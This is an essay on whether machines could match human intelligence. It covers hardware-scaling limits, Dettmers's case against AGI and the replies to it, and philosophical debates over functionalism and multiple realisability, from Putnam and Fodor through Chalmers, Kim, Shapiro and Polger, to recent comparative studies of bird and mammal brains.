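In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers (2025) argues that there is no such reason. Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods that let AI models run with less precise numbers. He complains that people who forecast artificial general intelligence treat computation as abstract, when it is physical.

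Before a processor can combine two pieces of information, it has to bring them together. Smaller transistors greatly reduce the resources needed to combine information, but Dettmers says they help less with moving it, which takes resources that grow with the square of the distance. Existing processors keep a small memory close to the circuits that calculate and larger ones farther away. All of these memories use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because signals have farther to go. Dettmers writes that manufacturers could easily make a chip that does 10¹⁹ operations a second, but that its memory could not supply data fast enough.

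He argues that graphics chips stopped improving in performance per unit of cost around 2018, and that later gains came from changes designers can make only once, such as shortening the numbers from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4. He expected improvements in how racks of chips work together to run out in 2026 or 2027. He holds that each equal step of progress takes exponentially more resources. Better chips used to offset this, and he expected that without them, building ever larger AI systems could continue for one or two more years.

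Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied within days. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20 percent of the arithmetic their chips could do, and systems answering users often use less than 10 percent. Fu also pointed out that the models of the day had been trained on older hardware, so their abilities did not yet reflect the newest clusters. Together AI sells computing services and has an interest in this conclusion, but the point about idle capacity is serious. However, even perfect software could make training at most five times faster on the same chips, and chips often sit idle because they are waiting for data, which is the problem Dettmers describes. When the two men appeared together on the MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers again stressed the movement of data and Fu stressed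 unused performance.

The evidence from recent chips is mixed. At its peak, the V100 of 2017 performs about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per watt. The H100 of 2022 performs about five times as many, partly because of the changes Dettmers lists. The later B200 is hardly more efficient than the H100 for 16-bit numbers. When Nvidia presented its next chip, Rubin, in January 2026, it claimed up to five times the speed of the B200's generation for running models with 4-bit numbers, and 2.8 times the memory bandwidth. Rubin also uses more power, and a manufacturer's peak figures are a poor guide to performance on real workloads. But such a large gain in bandwidth is hard to reconcile with the claim that graphics chips can no longer improve meaningfully, even though Dettmers did allow for better memory.

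*Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near* quotes an earlier prediction of his that chips would reach hard physical limits "within a couple of years" and that only about two more orders of magnitude were realistic. A commenter replied that computers performing 10¹⁸ operations a second already existed, and asked what could rule out another factor of 1,000.

Even a complete halt in chip progress would not show that machines cannot match people. Dettmers does not estimate how much computation matching people would take, and if Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is right, one or two existing cards can do the arithmetic. Dettmers's conclusion also depends partly on his definition of AGI, which requires a system to do physical work that makes economic sense. He expects robots to fall short of that because data about the physical world is expensive to collect. But he thinks highly of what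 digital systems can do with text and code. In January 2026 he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90 percent of both, and disclosed that a model had written over 95 percent of the text of his essay against AGI.

### From an efficient brain to an infeasible machine

Chirimuuta's central inference is that, because the brain exploits its material, no other material could feasibly do the same job. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion also requires that other materials offer no efficient methods of their own. A pendulum clock depends on gravity and a swinging weight, and a quartz watch on the vibrations of a crystal. Each exploits physical properties that the other lacks, yet both keep time, and the watch does it better on a tiny battery. Sarpeshkar's comparison supports the same point. He compared two ways of using a material, and the efficient one is not limited to living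 cells, since engineers can build analogue circuits in silicon.

Evolution may also have favoured keeping the brain's parts separable, as Beniaguev speculates in the preface to his thesis. Chip designers could always get more from one generation of technology by fitting a design to its quirks, but they then had to start again with the next. Those who kept the logical design separate from the physical details could improve each independently, and their approach prevailed. Beniaguev suggests, as a loosely grounded intuition, that evolution similarly favours parts with standard connections, such as neurons that communicate by spikes, because a change to one part is then less likely to disrupt the others. If he is right, evolution could favour separable parts even when they waste some resources, and Chirimuuta accepts that brains need not be perfectly efficient.

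Coffee and a slight fever both change the brain's chemistry, yet people still think well, so thought cannot depend on every molecular detail being exactly right. But a small dose of an anaesthetic stops thought, so some chemical details matter a great deal. Only experiments can show which ones a machine would have to reproduce.

The second condition is also stricter than capability requires, because a machine could lack some of a brain's cognitive capacities, such as consciousness, and still solve every problem that people can. Chirimuuta leaves room for such a machine by allowing for an alien form of intelligence.

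Go programs show how much the energy used by a method unlike the brain's can fall. Winfield writes that AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used about 50,000 times as much energy during a game as Lee did. (He compares it with the 170 kilocalories that Lee's whole body burned in two hours, which would put the machine at nearly 5 megawatts. The ratio fits better with about 1 megawatt for the machine and 20 watts for Lee's brain.) A year later, a successor running on a single machine with four specialised chips beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Its programmers had found a better way to play Go without copying any more of the brain.

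To extend her conclusion to capability in general, Chirimuuta would need a task that people can do because of their neurochemistry and that no practical program can do by other means. Learning is the most promising candidate she mentions. By their early teens, children have learned language from perhaps a hundred million words, whereas developers train large language models on trillions. If chemical processes at the synapse explain that difference, digital systems may continue to need far more data than people do. But a system that needs more data can still learn a lot, and its developers can train it once and then copy it.

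## The case that the same mind can be made of different materials

Functionalists think something made of a different material from a brain could have the same mental states as a person, such as beliefs and pains. They hold that a state is a pain or a belief because of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea has roots in Aristotle, but philosophers worked it out fully only in the last third of the twentieth century. Functionalism displaced a theory that tied minds much more closely to brains.

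### Is pain a brain state?

In the 1950s the philosophers U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart defended the identity theory, which holds that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. Scientists might discover that pain is a certain pattern of activity in nerve cells, much as they discovered that lightning is an electrical discharge. If so, a machine without nerve cells could not be in pain, even if it pulled its hand off a hot stove.

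The American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975) gave the best-known argument against the identity theory in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967. He first answered some philosophers who had concluded that pain cannot be a brain state because a person can know he is in pain without knowing anything about his brain. Putnam replied that a person can also know that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules, yet temperature is the average energy of moving molecules. He therefore treated the identity theory as a scientific hypothesis that could be true, but argued that it was unlikely.

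1. If pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain, then any creature is in pain exactly when its brain is in that state.
2. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all feel pain, and so perhaps can creatures on other planets.
3. Brains that differ so much are unlikely to share one physical and chemical state that occurs whenever their owners are in pain and at no other time.

Therefore pain is probably not a physical and chemical state of the brain.

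Putnam admitted that premise 3 could be wrong. The eyes of octopuses and mammals have almost the same structure, although they evolved separately and from different kinds of cell, so evolution might also have produced the same physical basis for pain more than once. But the identity theory covers every mental state, so it fails if even one, such as hunger, has one physical basis in octopuses and another in mammals. The theory's defenders could call "the octopus state or the mammal state" a single brain state, but Putnam thought this too contrived to take seriously.

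He found it "overwhelmingly probable" that such a case exists, but he offered no measurements of hunger in octopuses, and the paper contains little that would persuade a reader who doubts the claim. Jaegwon Kim, Lawrence Shapiro and Thomas Polger have criticised arguments of this kind, as the next section explains.

### A state defined by a table

Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state, which a creature has because of how its parts are organised. Many ordinary words also name things by what they do. Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, gives the example of a carburettor, which is anything that mixes fuel and air in an engine, whatever metal it is made of.

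Putnam made the idea exact by borrowing the machine table from Turing's work. The table gives the machine's output and next state for each combination of state and input. Block's example is a machine that reports whether it has received an odd or an even number of signals. It needs only two states, S1 and S2, and starts in S1.

Here are two ways to build it. One is a disc behind a small window, and each button press rotates the disc half a turn to show "odd" or "even". The other is a circuit that holds a low or high voltage, and each press switches the voltage and lights one of two labelled lamps. The first three columns are the machine table, and the last two give the physical states that fill the roles.

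| Current state | Output when someone presses the button | Next state | In the disc machine | In the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | "Odd" | S2 | "Even" side faces the window | Low voltage |
| S2 | "Even" | S1 | "Odd" side faces the window | High voltage |

After three presses, both machines have given "odd", "even", "odd" and are in S2. S1 can be defined in terms of button presses and words, without mentioning disc positions or voltages. It is the first of two states, where a press in the first produces "odd" and leads to the second, and a press in the second produces "even" and leads back to the first.

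Functionalists define mental states in the same way. Block illustrates this with a deliberately silly theory on which sitting on a tack causes pain, and pain causes anxiety and a cry of "ouch". The definition replaces the words "pain" and "anxiety" with P and Q:

x is in pain = there are states P and Q such that sitting on a tack causes P, P causes both Q and saying "ouch", and x is in P.

A serious theory would connect hundreds of states to one another, but the definition would have the same form. Whatever state fills the role of P in a creature is that creature's pain, whether the state is activity in neurons or in something else.

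Putnam's own tables were more flexible than the one above. Their inputs were signals from sense organs, their outputs were movements, and they gave only the probability of each next state. He thought that a creature able to feel pain must also have something like preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally respond to damage and whose signals it strongly prefers to avoid. He also required that none of its parts have this kind of organisation on their own, so a swarm of bees would not count as one creature in pain.

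Putnam's positive argument starts from how people recognise mental states in animals. People would call an animal thirsty only if it tended to look for water and stopped looking once it had drunk enough. Similar behaviour is some evidence that two animals are organised similarly, but much weaker evidence that their insides are physically alike. He therefore thought psychologists were more likely than neurophysiologists to find laws that hold across species.

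### Block and Fodor on the evidence and the table

Block and Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who did most to develop functionalism alongside Putnam, set out the evidence more fully in *What Psychological States are Not* (1972). The paper gave three reasons to expect that the same mental state has different physical bases.

The brain can reorganise itself. In most right-handed people the left hemisphere handles language, but if it is injured early in life, the right hemisphere can take over. Evolution often produces similar behaviour in different ways, so distantly related animals may have similar psychologies despite different physiologies. And if a machine can have mental states at all, engineers could probably build one that was psychologically like an animal but had a different physical basis.

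These reasons support different amounts of variation. The right hemisphere has the same kinds of cell as the left, so when it takes over language, that is evidence that the location can change, but not that language could work in silicon. Octopuses and people both have neurons. Only the machine example involves a very different material. Block and Fodor think such a machine is likely to be possible if machines can have mental states, but they do not show that it is.

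They then argued that Putnam's machine table could not be right as it stood. A machine with one table is in only one state at a time, but a person can have a headache while worrying about the rent. A table also lists a finite number of states, but people could form an unlimited number of beliefs (that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 2 = 4 and so on) if memory and lifespan were not limited. Finally, the table distinguishes states too finely. If one person tends to say "damn" on stubbing a toe and another says "darn", their pains lead to different outputs and so count as different states. Any state that leads to those pains then also differs, and the difference can spread until the two people have no mental states in common.

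Block and Fodor pointed out that these problems do not refute functionalism in general. The table could describe several machines working in parallel, and a belief could correspond to a more abstract property of what a machine computes, such as having just completed a certain proof. They were more worried about experience. Two people might have states with the same causes and effects, yet one might see red where the other sees blue, or one might feel nothing. If that can happen, no table of causes and effects will fully define what it is like to be in pain.

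### Money and the laws of psychology

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from minds to every science above physics. Many philosophers held that all these sciences would eventually reduce to physics. For a law of economics, "events of kind S₁ bring about events of kind S₂", a reduction in this sense needs two bridge laws and a law of physics:

S₁ ↔ P₁ and S₂ ↔ P₂ (bridge laws)

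P₁ → P₂ (law of physics)

The bridge laws match each economic kind with one physical kind, and the economic law then follows from the physical one.

Fodor's example was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. Roughly, when two kinds of money have the same official value, people spend the kind they think is worse and keep the other. Every payment is a physical event, but some involve strings of shell beads, some dollar bills and some signing a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be an enormous list joined by "or", whose items had nothing in common except that people use them as money. It would also have to cover every form of money that people could invent. Fodor thought it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if such a list picked out a kind that was useful in physics.

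A defender of reduction could call the whole list a bridge law, but Fodor replied that joining laws with "or" does not produce a new law. Sunlight on green plants makes carbohydrates, and friction makes heat, but nobody would say it is a law that either sunlight on plants or friction makes either carbohydrates or heat. Psychology may be in the same position as economics. If different nervous systems, or different parts of one nervous system, do the same psychological job in different ways, psychologists can discover laws that neurologists could not state in their own terms.

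This argument does not require minds or money to contain anything nonphysical. Fodor accepts token physicalism, the view that each individual mental event, such as one person's toothache this morning, is a physical event. He rejects type physicalism, the view that toothache in general is a single physical kind. He can therefore accept that the brain works by physical law alone, as premise 2 of the argument from ordinary matter requires, and still deny that the right description of thinking is a description of brain tissue.

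Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, criticises this reasoning and argues that one of its premises implies a form of reductionism. That dispute is about how the sciences explain things. Even if physics could in principle explain every individual payment, people could still pay with beads or with cheques.

Fodor thought it increasingly likely that computers could have psychological states, which went further than the evidence of his time. He took from Putnam the idea that equivalent computers can be built "out of practically anything". This is correct about computation, as the beer-can computer shows. But it supports his conclusion about minds only if having a mind consists in having the right organisation, which defenders of the identity theory deny.

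### Replacing neurons one at a time

In the 1980s, several philosophers discussed a thought experiment meant to support this missing step. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) develops it in the most detail. In it, surgeons replace one of a man's neurons with a silicon chip that does exactly the same job. The chip has sensors that take in electrical and chemical signals, and other devices that turn its results back into signals of the right kind. Next the surgeons replace a neighbouring neuron and let the two chips communicate directly. They continue until no neurons remain. If other cells matter, such as glial cells, the surgeons replace those too.

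The man's behaviour stays the same throughout because, by stipulation, each chip sends the signals its neuron would have sent. His muscles receive the same signals as before, so he solves the same crossword and tells the same jokes. If surgeons could do this, the result would be an artificial system with human intelligence.

The thought experiment assumes, without giving evidence, that someone can make working replacement parts. Searle suggested that a patient might instead become paralysed as the chips went in. Chalmers answers that such a patient would not have kept the same organisation, so the case would be irrelevant to his principle. He sees little evidence that no silicon chip can do what a neuron does, but says that if this were true, there would be no silicon copies for the principle to apply to. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, likewise notes that the principle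 is compatible with laws of nature that allow only neurons, glia and similar materials to have the organisation a conscious system needs. Anyone who concludes that silicon can match a brain therefore needs a separate argument that silicon parts can do what neurons do, such as a defence of premise 4.

Chalmers uses the case to argue that any system with the same fine-grained organisation as a conscious person will have the same kind of experience. Suppose he is wrong, and the man with a silicon brain experiences nothing. His experience must then have disappeared at some point during the replacement. If it disappeared all at once, replacing a single neuron took him from rich experience to none, which would be unlike anything else in nature. If it faded, there was a time when he saw only a pale pink where he used to see bright red. He would still have insisted that the red was vivid, because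 his behaviour did not change. He would have been thinking clearly and paying attention, yet wrong about almost everything he was experiencing.

Searle accepted that something like this could happen. He imagined a patient who realises in horror that he is going blind but hears his own voice calmly say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replied that nothing in the patient's brain would produce the horror, because the remaining neurons are doing what they always did and the chips are doing what the neurons they replaced did.

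In a second version, the surgeons build a silicon copy of part of the man's visual system, at most a tenth of his brain, and install a switch between the neurons and the copy. If the material affected the colours he saw, they could choose a part for which an apple would look red to him when the neurons were connected and blue when the copy was. They could flip the switch back and forth while he stared at the apple, and he would never notice the colour change. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than gradual fading.

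He says these arguments make their conclusion plausible but do not prove it. They assume that a rational person who is paying attention cannot be badly wrong about his own experience. This assumption is reasonable for people with ordinary brains, the only cases anyone has observed, but someone who thinks that experience depends on living tissue could reply that it might fail once the tissue is gone. That reply would not affect the conclusion about behaviour, which does not depend on the assumption.

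### Could a rock run any program?

Functionalism holds that the right organisation is enough for a mind. Block objected that, on this view, too many things might have minds. A vast number of people, each following a small part of a table of rules and together controlling a robot by radio, could have the same organisation as a brain, yet it seems strange that the group would feel a pain that none of its members felt. Chalmers answers that 100 billion neurons together do feel pain, and that this is just as strange.

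Putnam, who had turned against functionalism by the 1980s, raised a more radical objection. In his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he claimed to prove that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains the proof with a rock and an automaton that alternates between states A and B.

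Watch the rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and divide the time into seven one-minute stages. Heat, light and gravity from its surroundings are always changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Call the range of states it goes through in each minute s₁, s₂ and so on up to s₇. Now define two new states of the rock:

a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇

b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

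Over the seven minutes, the rock goes through states a, b, a, b, a, b, a. If a stands for A and b for B, the rock has done what the automaton does. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs, however complicated, because one can always group the rock's states to fit. Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor popular in the 1980s. Oron Shagrir points out in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that if running the right program is enough for a mind, then a rock has a mind and every human brain has infinitely many.

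Chalmers replies that the rock only happened to go through the right sequence. A system implements an automaton only if it would also have made the right moves in other circumstances. If a lorry had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state that is neither a nor b, while a real implementation would still have gone from A to B. The system must also have physical states that correspond to the parts of the table it never used. If the automaton goes from C to D whenever it is started in C, some state of the rock must correspond to C and reliably lead to the state that corresponds to D.

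Block makes the same point with a bucket of water. Someone who shouts "one" at it twice can pair the water's condition at each shout with S1 and S2, and the heat it gave off with "odd" and "even". But they make up the pairing afterwards, whereas the disc machine would answer the next press correctly even if that press came an hour late.

Chalmers himself shows that this reply is not quite enough. Suppose the rock contains a "clock", which can be any part that reliably goes through a long series of states, and a "dial", which can be any part that stays in whatever position it is put. When the dial is at 1, the clock's successive states can stand for the sequence that begins at A, when it is at 2, they can stand for the sequence that begins at C, and so on. The clock would keep running whatever happened nearby, so the system passes the test of what it would have done in other circumstances.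 Most physical objects probably contain such a clock and dial.

The test therefore has to depend on how a system is put together. In the paper on neuron replacement, Chalmers describes an organisation as a set of separate components, each with its own states, and rules for how each component's next state depends on the others and on outside inputs. A brain described neuron by neuron has billions of such components. To have the same organisation, a rock would need billions of distinct parts that affected one another just as the neurons do, including in situations that never arose. Adding a clock and a dial to the rock does not give it this structure. The 1996 paper develops a stricter account of implementation, which rules out nearly everything that was not built or evolved to have the organisation in question.

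In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder to Chalmers, the cyberneticist Mark Bishop objects to the whole approach. It is puzzling how a person's present experience could depend on what her brain would have done in a situation that never happened. Capability raises no such puzzle. People use a calculator because it would give the right answer to whatever sum they entered. Nobody can use Searle's wall to write a letter, because the wall does not respond to typing, and anyone trying to read the letter in its molecules would have to know the text already. So even if the objection about rocks defeated functionalism as a theory of mind, it would not show that capability is easy to find in ordinary objects, or that computers lack it.

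### What the thesis implies for machines

If pains, beliefs and plans can occur in a different material, so can the thinking that people do with them, and a system made of that material could be as intelligent as a person. Multiple realisability therefore supports the possibility claim. It gives less support to the digital claim, because a causal role can involve chemistry and functionalism does not require every such role to be a computation. Multiple realisability is also a weaker thesis than medium independence. Mousetraps, for example, are multiply realisable because they can work by a spring or by glue, but they are not medium independent because each of them has to hold a mouse.

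The thesis neither supports nor rules out the size claim. The machine table for odd and even numbers doesn't specify the machine's weight, speed or power. The disc could be as small as a watch wheel or as large as a fairground ride and still be in S1 before the first press. Similarly, a million dollars is the same sum whether it is a cheque that weighs about a gram or 100 million pennies that weigh 250 tonnes.

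Speed can differ just as much. Chalmers extends his argument to a single clerk who does the work of every neuron in turn and keeps track of them all on paper. At one operation a second, the clerk would need over 300,000 years to reproduce one second of brain activity, even at 10¹³ operations, the lowest figure in Carlsmith's main range. By Chalmers's principle, the system would still have the experience that a brain has in that second.

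Chalmers briefly considers the objection that silicon parts might not fit in the skull, but sets it aside as a technical matter with no bearing on the principle. That is fair when the subject is consciousness, but whether the parts fit is the main question for the size claim. If 86 billion neurons share 1.3 million cubic millimetres and 20 watts equally, each has a cube about 25 micrometres wide, roughly a third of the width of a hair, and a quarter of a billionth of a watt. If each replacement chip needed a cubic millimetre instead, together they would fill 86 cubic metres, about the volume of a large lorry's trailer. The chips could sit in the lorry and communicate with the man's body by radio, and if the signals arrived in time, he would behave as he always had.

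Adding functionalism to the argument from ordinary matter does not fix the scaling fallacy, because a functionalist can accept or reject premise 5, which concerns size, mass and power.

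## The case that minds depend on particular mechanisms or on living matter

Functionalists such as Putnam and Fodor argue that brains vary too much for a mind to require any one mechanism. Since the late 1960s, some philosophers have replied that brains vary less than the two supposed, or that the variation matters less. Others, including John Searle and the neuroscientist Anil Seth, tie understanding or consciousness to the physical powers of brains or to being alive. Most of these critics question what a machine's states are, or whether it feels anything, rather than what it can do.

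### One pain for people, another for Martians

David Lewis answered Putnam in 1969 with a lottery example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* retells. The statements that there is only one winning number, that it is 03, and that it is 61 contradict one another unless each week has its own winning number, 03 this week and 61 last week. Lewis thought the identity theory needed a similar qualification. Pain can be one physical state per type of nervous system, such as the firing of certain nerve fibres in people and something else in molluscs.

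In a 1980 paper, Lewis extended this to an imaginary Martian whose mind works by hydraulics. When someone pinches the Martian, small cavities in his feet swell with fluid, and no nerve fibres fire. He groans, writhes and tries to make the pinching stop. The swelling does in Martians what pain does in people, so Lewis counts it as pain. A robot could be in pain in the same way, so his view allows machines to have both intelligence and mental states.

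Physicists already treat temperature this way. In a gas, temperature is the average energy of the moving molecules, but a vacuum has a temperature too, despite containing no molecules. Critics of Lewis object that brains also differ from person to person, and that one person's brain changes after an injury. "Pain in people" might then have to shrink to "pain in Anna this year", which is too narrow for a science. The philosopher John Bickle replies that the molecular basis of temperature varies just as much. Countless arrangements of molecules give the same jar of gas the same temperature, yet physicists still count temperature as a textbook case of reduction.

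### Is pain like jade?

Jaegwon Kim argued in 1992 that multiple realisability would damage psychology more than it would damage the identity theory. His example was jade, which people long took for one mineral but is in fact two, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a gemmologist tests a thousand pieces of jade, finds them all green, and then learns that they were all jadeite. She has no reason to expect that nephrite is green. "Jade" is a useful word for jewellers, but it does not name a kind of thing that scientists can discover laws about.

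Kim argued that if the physical states underlying pain in people, octopuses and perhaps robots share the important physical properties, pain is a single physical kind after all. If they do not, pain, like jade, is not a single kind, and psychologists can't learn about pain in octopuses by studying it in people. He supported this with the principle that a particular pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realises it, so pains with very different physical bases have different causal powers and belong to different scientific kinds. Psychology would then split into human psychology, octopus psychology and so on, each of which could reduce to the study of one type of nervous system.

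Fodor replied in 1997 that pain is not like jade. Jade is only two minerals, whereas anything that filled the role of pain would count as pain, including things nobody has met. He thought research would have to settle whether a finding about one creature's pain holds for another's. He admitted that he did not know why very different physical systems should obey the same psychological laws.

Findings about some kinds do carry over from one material to another, as Fodor needs. An engineer who measures how the lift of a wooden wing changes with its angle can use the result for an aluminium wing of the same shape. Other kinds are more like jade. Colin Klein pointed out in 2008 that few discoveries about brittle steel apply to brittle glass, although materials scientists call both brittle. Nobody yet knows whether findings about pain or memory would carry over between very different systems, because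 almost all psychology is about people and other mammals.

If Kim is right, a silicon system might not share our mental kinds, and "belief" might mean one thing in people and another in machines. But his principle would also give the machine's states all the causal powers of its circuits, and nothing in his argument limits what those circuits could do.

### Coarse minds and fine brains

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that defenders of multiple realisability describe minds in less detail than brains. If a person and an octopus are both described simply as hungry, their mental states look the same, while a cell-by-cell comparison of their brains makes their physical states look different. But if the description of hunger includes what each animal wants to eat and how much danger it will risk to get it, their mental states differ too. Alternatively, a less detailed description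 of both brains would reveal similarities. Bechtel and Mundale held that mental and neural kinds match across species when both are described in equal detail.

Their evidence came from the study of vision and the history of brain mapping. Neuroscientists have worked out much of how people see by experimenting on macaques, which would make little sense if the two species saw by unrelated mechanisms. Kenneth Aizawa, a defender of multiple realisation, answers that scientists can usefully compare two brains without assuming they work in the same way. Carrie Figdor adds that neuroscientists have a word, degeneracy, for cases in which different structures do the same job. Brain scans sometimes show different areas active when different people do the same task, or when one person does it twice.

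The macaque evidence is also limited because macaques and people inherited their visual systems from a common ancestor. Lawrence Shapiro, a critic of multiple realisability, has pointed out that a proper test needs different brains that produce similar abilities.

### Shapiro's corkscrews

Shapiro asked in 2000 what it takes for two things to do the same job in different ways. Two waiter's corkscrews of the same design, one steel and one aluminium, pull corks by the same mechanism, so Shapiro does not count them as two realisations of a corkscrew despite the different metals. If two devices differ in the properties that enable them to do the job, he argues, they are different kinds of thing, and the only laws that cover both are "numbingly dull", such as the law that both remove corks.

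Carl Gillett replied that Shapiro should look for the difference in the corkscrews' parts, because scientists usually explain a property of a whole by the properties of its parts. A corkscrew is rigid because of its atoms and the bonds between them, and these differ between steel and aluminium. On this view, the two corkscrews do realise rigidity differently. Gillett and Aizawa claim that this sort of multiple realisation occurs at every level of the nervous system, from proteins upwards, and that it troubles philosophers much more than neuroscientists.

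Shapiro's argument weighs less against machine minds than it first seems to. By his standard, replacing a man's neurons with chips that do the same job may be like changing the metal of a corkscrew. If so, the man still has the same kind of mind and, described neuron by neuron, the same mechanism. Anyone who uses the corkscrew example to argue against silicon minds needs to show that silicon differs from neurons in a way that matters to thinking.

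### Four tests for a true case

With Thomas Polger, Shapiro turned these ideas into a set of tests. In *The Multiple Realization Book*, Polger and Shapiro (2016) count two systems as a true case only if they pass all of these:

1. Both systems do the same thing, described as the relevant science describes it.
2. They do it by different mechanisms.
3. The differences between the mechanisms help to explain how both manage to do the same thing.
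4. These differences are more than the ordinary variation found among systems of one kind.

Camera eyes like ours and the compound eyes of insects pass. Both form images, one with a single lens and the other with an array of small tubes, each with its own lens. Other well-known cases fail, including an experiment in which researchers redirected the developing visual nerves of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets responded to light as something seen, which looked like vision with a new mechanism. But they told visual patterns apart less well than normal ferrets did, so the case fails the first test.

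Polger and Shapiro conclude that true cases of multiple realization, in which physically different systems have the same kind of mental state, are much rarer than most philosophers believe. They defend a modest identity theory, on which many mental kinds are brain kinds, with some exceptions. They add that two systems that behave alike need not share the same psychological process. A machine could therefore match everything a person does through processes that a psychologist would not call reasoning or memory. That would count against its having the same mental states as a person, but it would not make the machine less capable.

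How strict the tests are depends on how one applies them, as a dispute over owl monkeys shows. After experimenters cut the nerve from the palm side of a monkey's first two fingers, the brain area that had served that side began to respond to touch on the back of the fingers. Polger and Shapiro say that the area took on a new job, so this is not a case of one job being done in two ways. Mallatt and Feinberg (2021), in *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, count it as two mechanisms for the same ability, because two areas now respond to touch on the back of the fingers where only one did before.

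Aizawa's main counterexample is what he calls compensatory differences. The electrical resistance of a wire is

R = ρl / A,

where ρ is the resistivity of its material, l its length and A its cross-sectional area. An engineer who doubles the length can keep the resistance the same by doubling the area, or by using a material with half the resistivity. The result is exactly the same each time, so nobody can object that the wires only do roughly the same thing. Polger and Shapiro answer that the wires all resist current in the same way and differ only in amounts.

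Mallatt and Feinberg give the example of the very fast nerve fibres that help squid and fish escape danger. The squid's fibre is fast because its axon is wide, at 1 to 1.5 millimetres across. The fish's axon is less than a tenth of a millimetre wide, but it is coated in myelin, a fatty insulator. This seems more than a difference of amount, since insulating a fibre is a different method from thickening it. The example also shows that living tissue can do similar work in very different amounts of space.

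In *Polger and Shapiro on realization and multiple realization*, Aizawa (2022) rejects the account of realisation behind the tests. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* accepts the tests with some changes and argues that living things pass them more often than Polger and Shapiro suggest.

### Does computing guarantee it?

Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, argue that even if the mind is a computer, it does not follow that it can run on different materials. Many people think it does follow, but they confuse two meanings of "abstract". The word can describe a mathematical object that has no material at all, such as a Turing machine with an endless tape, or an account of a physical thing that leaves out details. Describing a brain process without mentioning its chemistry does not make it multiply realisable, any more than calling water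 "the stuff that fills the oceans" makes water multiply realisable.

Polger and Shapiro make the same objection to medium independence, which the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini treats as the defining feature of computation. In his account, a computation depends only on differences between parts of a signal along certain dimensions, such as a neuron's firing rate. They reply that these differences are themselves physical, so a material that cannot produce and react to them cannot carry out the computation. How many materials can do so has to be investigated case by case.

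They also use Fodor's favourite example, Gresham's law, against him. The law originally concerned coins whose metal was supposed to be worth their face value, and the bad money was coins that had lost metal through wear or clipping. The law therefore holds because the money's material matters, although it can hold for many kinds of coin.

This is a fair objection to a quick inference from "the mind computes" to "the mind can run on anything". It does not affect the argument from physics for the digital claim, which does not depend on whether the brain itself computes. Polger and Shapiro also allow that some physical computers might run in many materials. They conclude that nobody should take multiple realisation for granted.

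### Birds and mammals

Birds and mammals are good candidates for a true case because their last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago and had a small, simple pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. The pallium grew large separately in the two groups. Most of it became the cortex in mammals, with six thin layers of cells, while much of it in birds consists of clusters of cells.

The two groups share some demanding abilities. In one study that impressed Mallatt and Feinberg, crows reported whether they had seen something, as monkeys can, while researchers recorded single neurons whose activity tracked what the birds perceived. This supports the first of the four tests, at least at the level of detail scientists use to compare crows with monkeys.

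The second test is harder. Polger and Shapiro hold that birds and mammals share the same basic circuit, in which one type of neuron receives input, another passes signals within the pallium, and a third sends output. Mallatt and Feinberg answer that the lamprey, a jawless fish with a tiny brain, has this circuit too but lacks the higher abilities, so the circuit alone cannot explain them. They point to differences in the fuller wiring. In birds, the middle neurons send more feedback to the input neurons, and some input neurons connect directly to a region that helps select movements. The areas for complex thought lie at the front of the pallium in mammals and at the back in birds.

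That is good evidence that the mechanisms differ, but Mallatt and Feinberg say only that these differences *could* be what makes the abilities alike. The third test remains open until someone shows how each circuit produces, for example, a crow's or a monkey's report of what it saw.

Two studies published in *Science* in February 2025 compared how these brains develop and what cells they contain. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025) examined when the neurons of matching sensory circuits form in chicks, geckos and mice, and which genes are active in individual cells. The neurons arise at different times and in different regions of the embryonic brain. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, a member of the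 team, compared the circuits to the wings of birds and bats.

The study shows that similar circuits have different origins, but it did not test what the animals can do. Different origins do not imply different mechanisms, and the study describes the finished circuits as equivalent in structure and function. If evolution reached nearly the same circuit by separate routes, that suggests few designs work well, as Shapiro has argued since 2004. He thinks physical constraints allow only a handful of mechanisms for a mental ability, where Putnam's followers expected a huge number.

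The other study, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, compared catalogues of cell types from chickens, mice and reptiles. Birds, mammals and reptiles share most types of inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons. Their excitatory neurons, which activate other neurons, are similar in the region around the hippocampus but have diverged elsewhere. Because the finished brains differ, and not just their origins, this is better evidence for different mechanisms. Again, though, the researchers did not connect the cell types to particular abilities.

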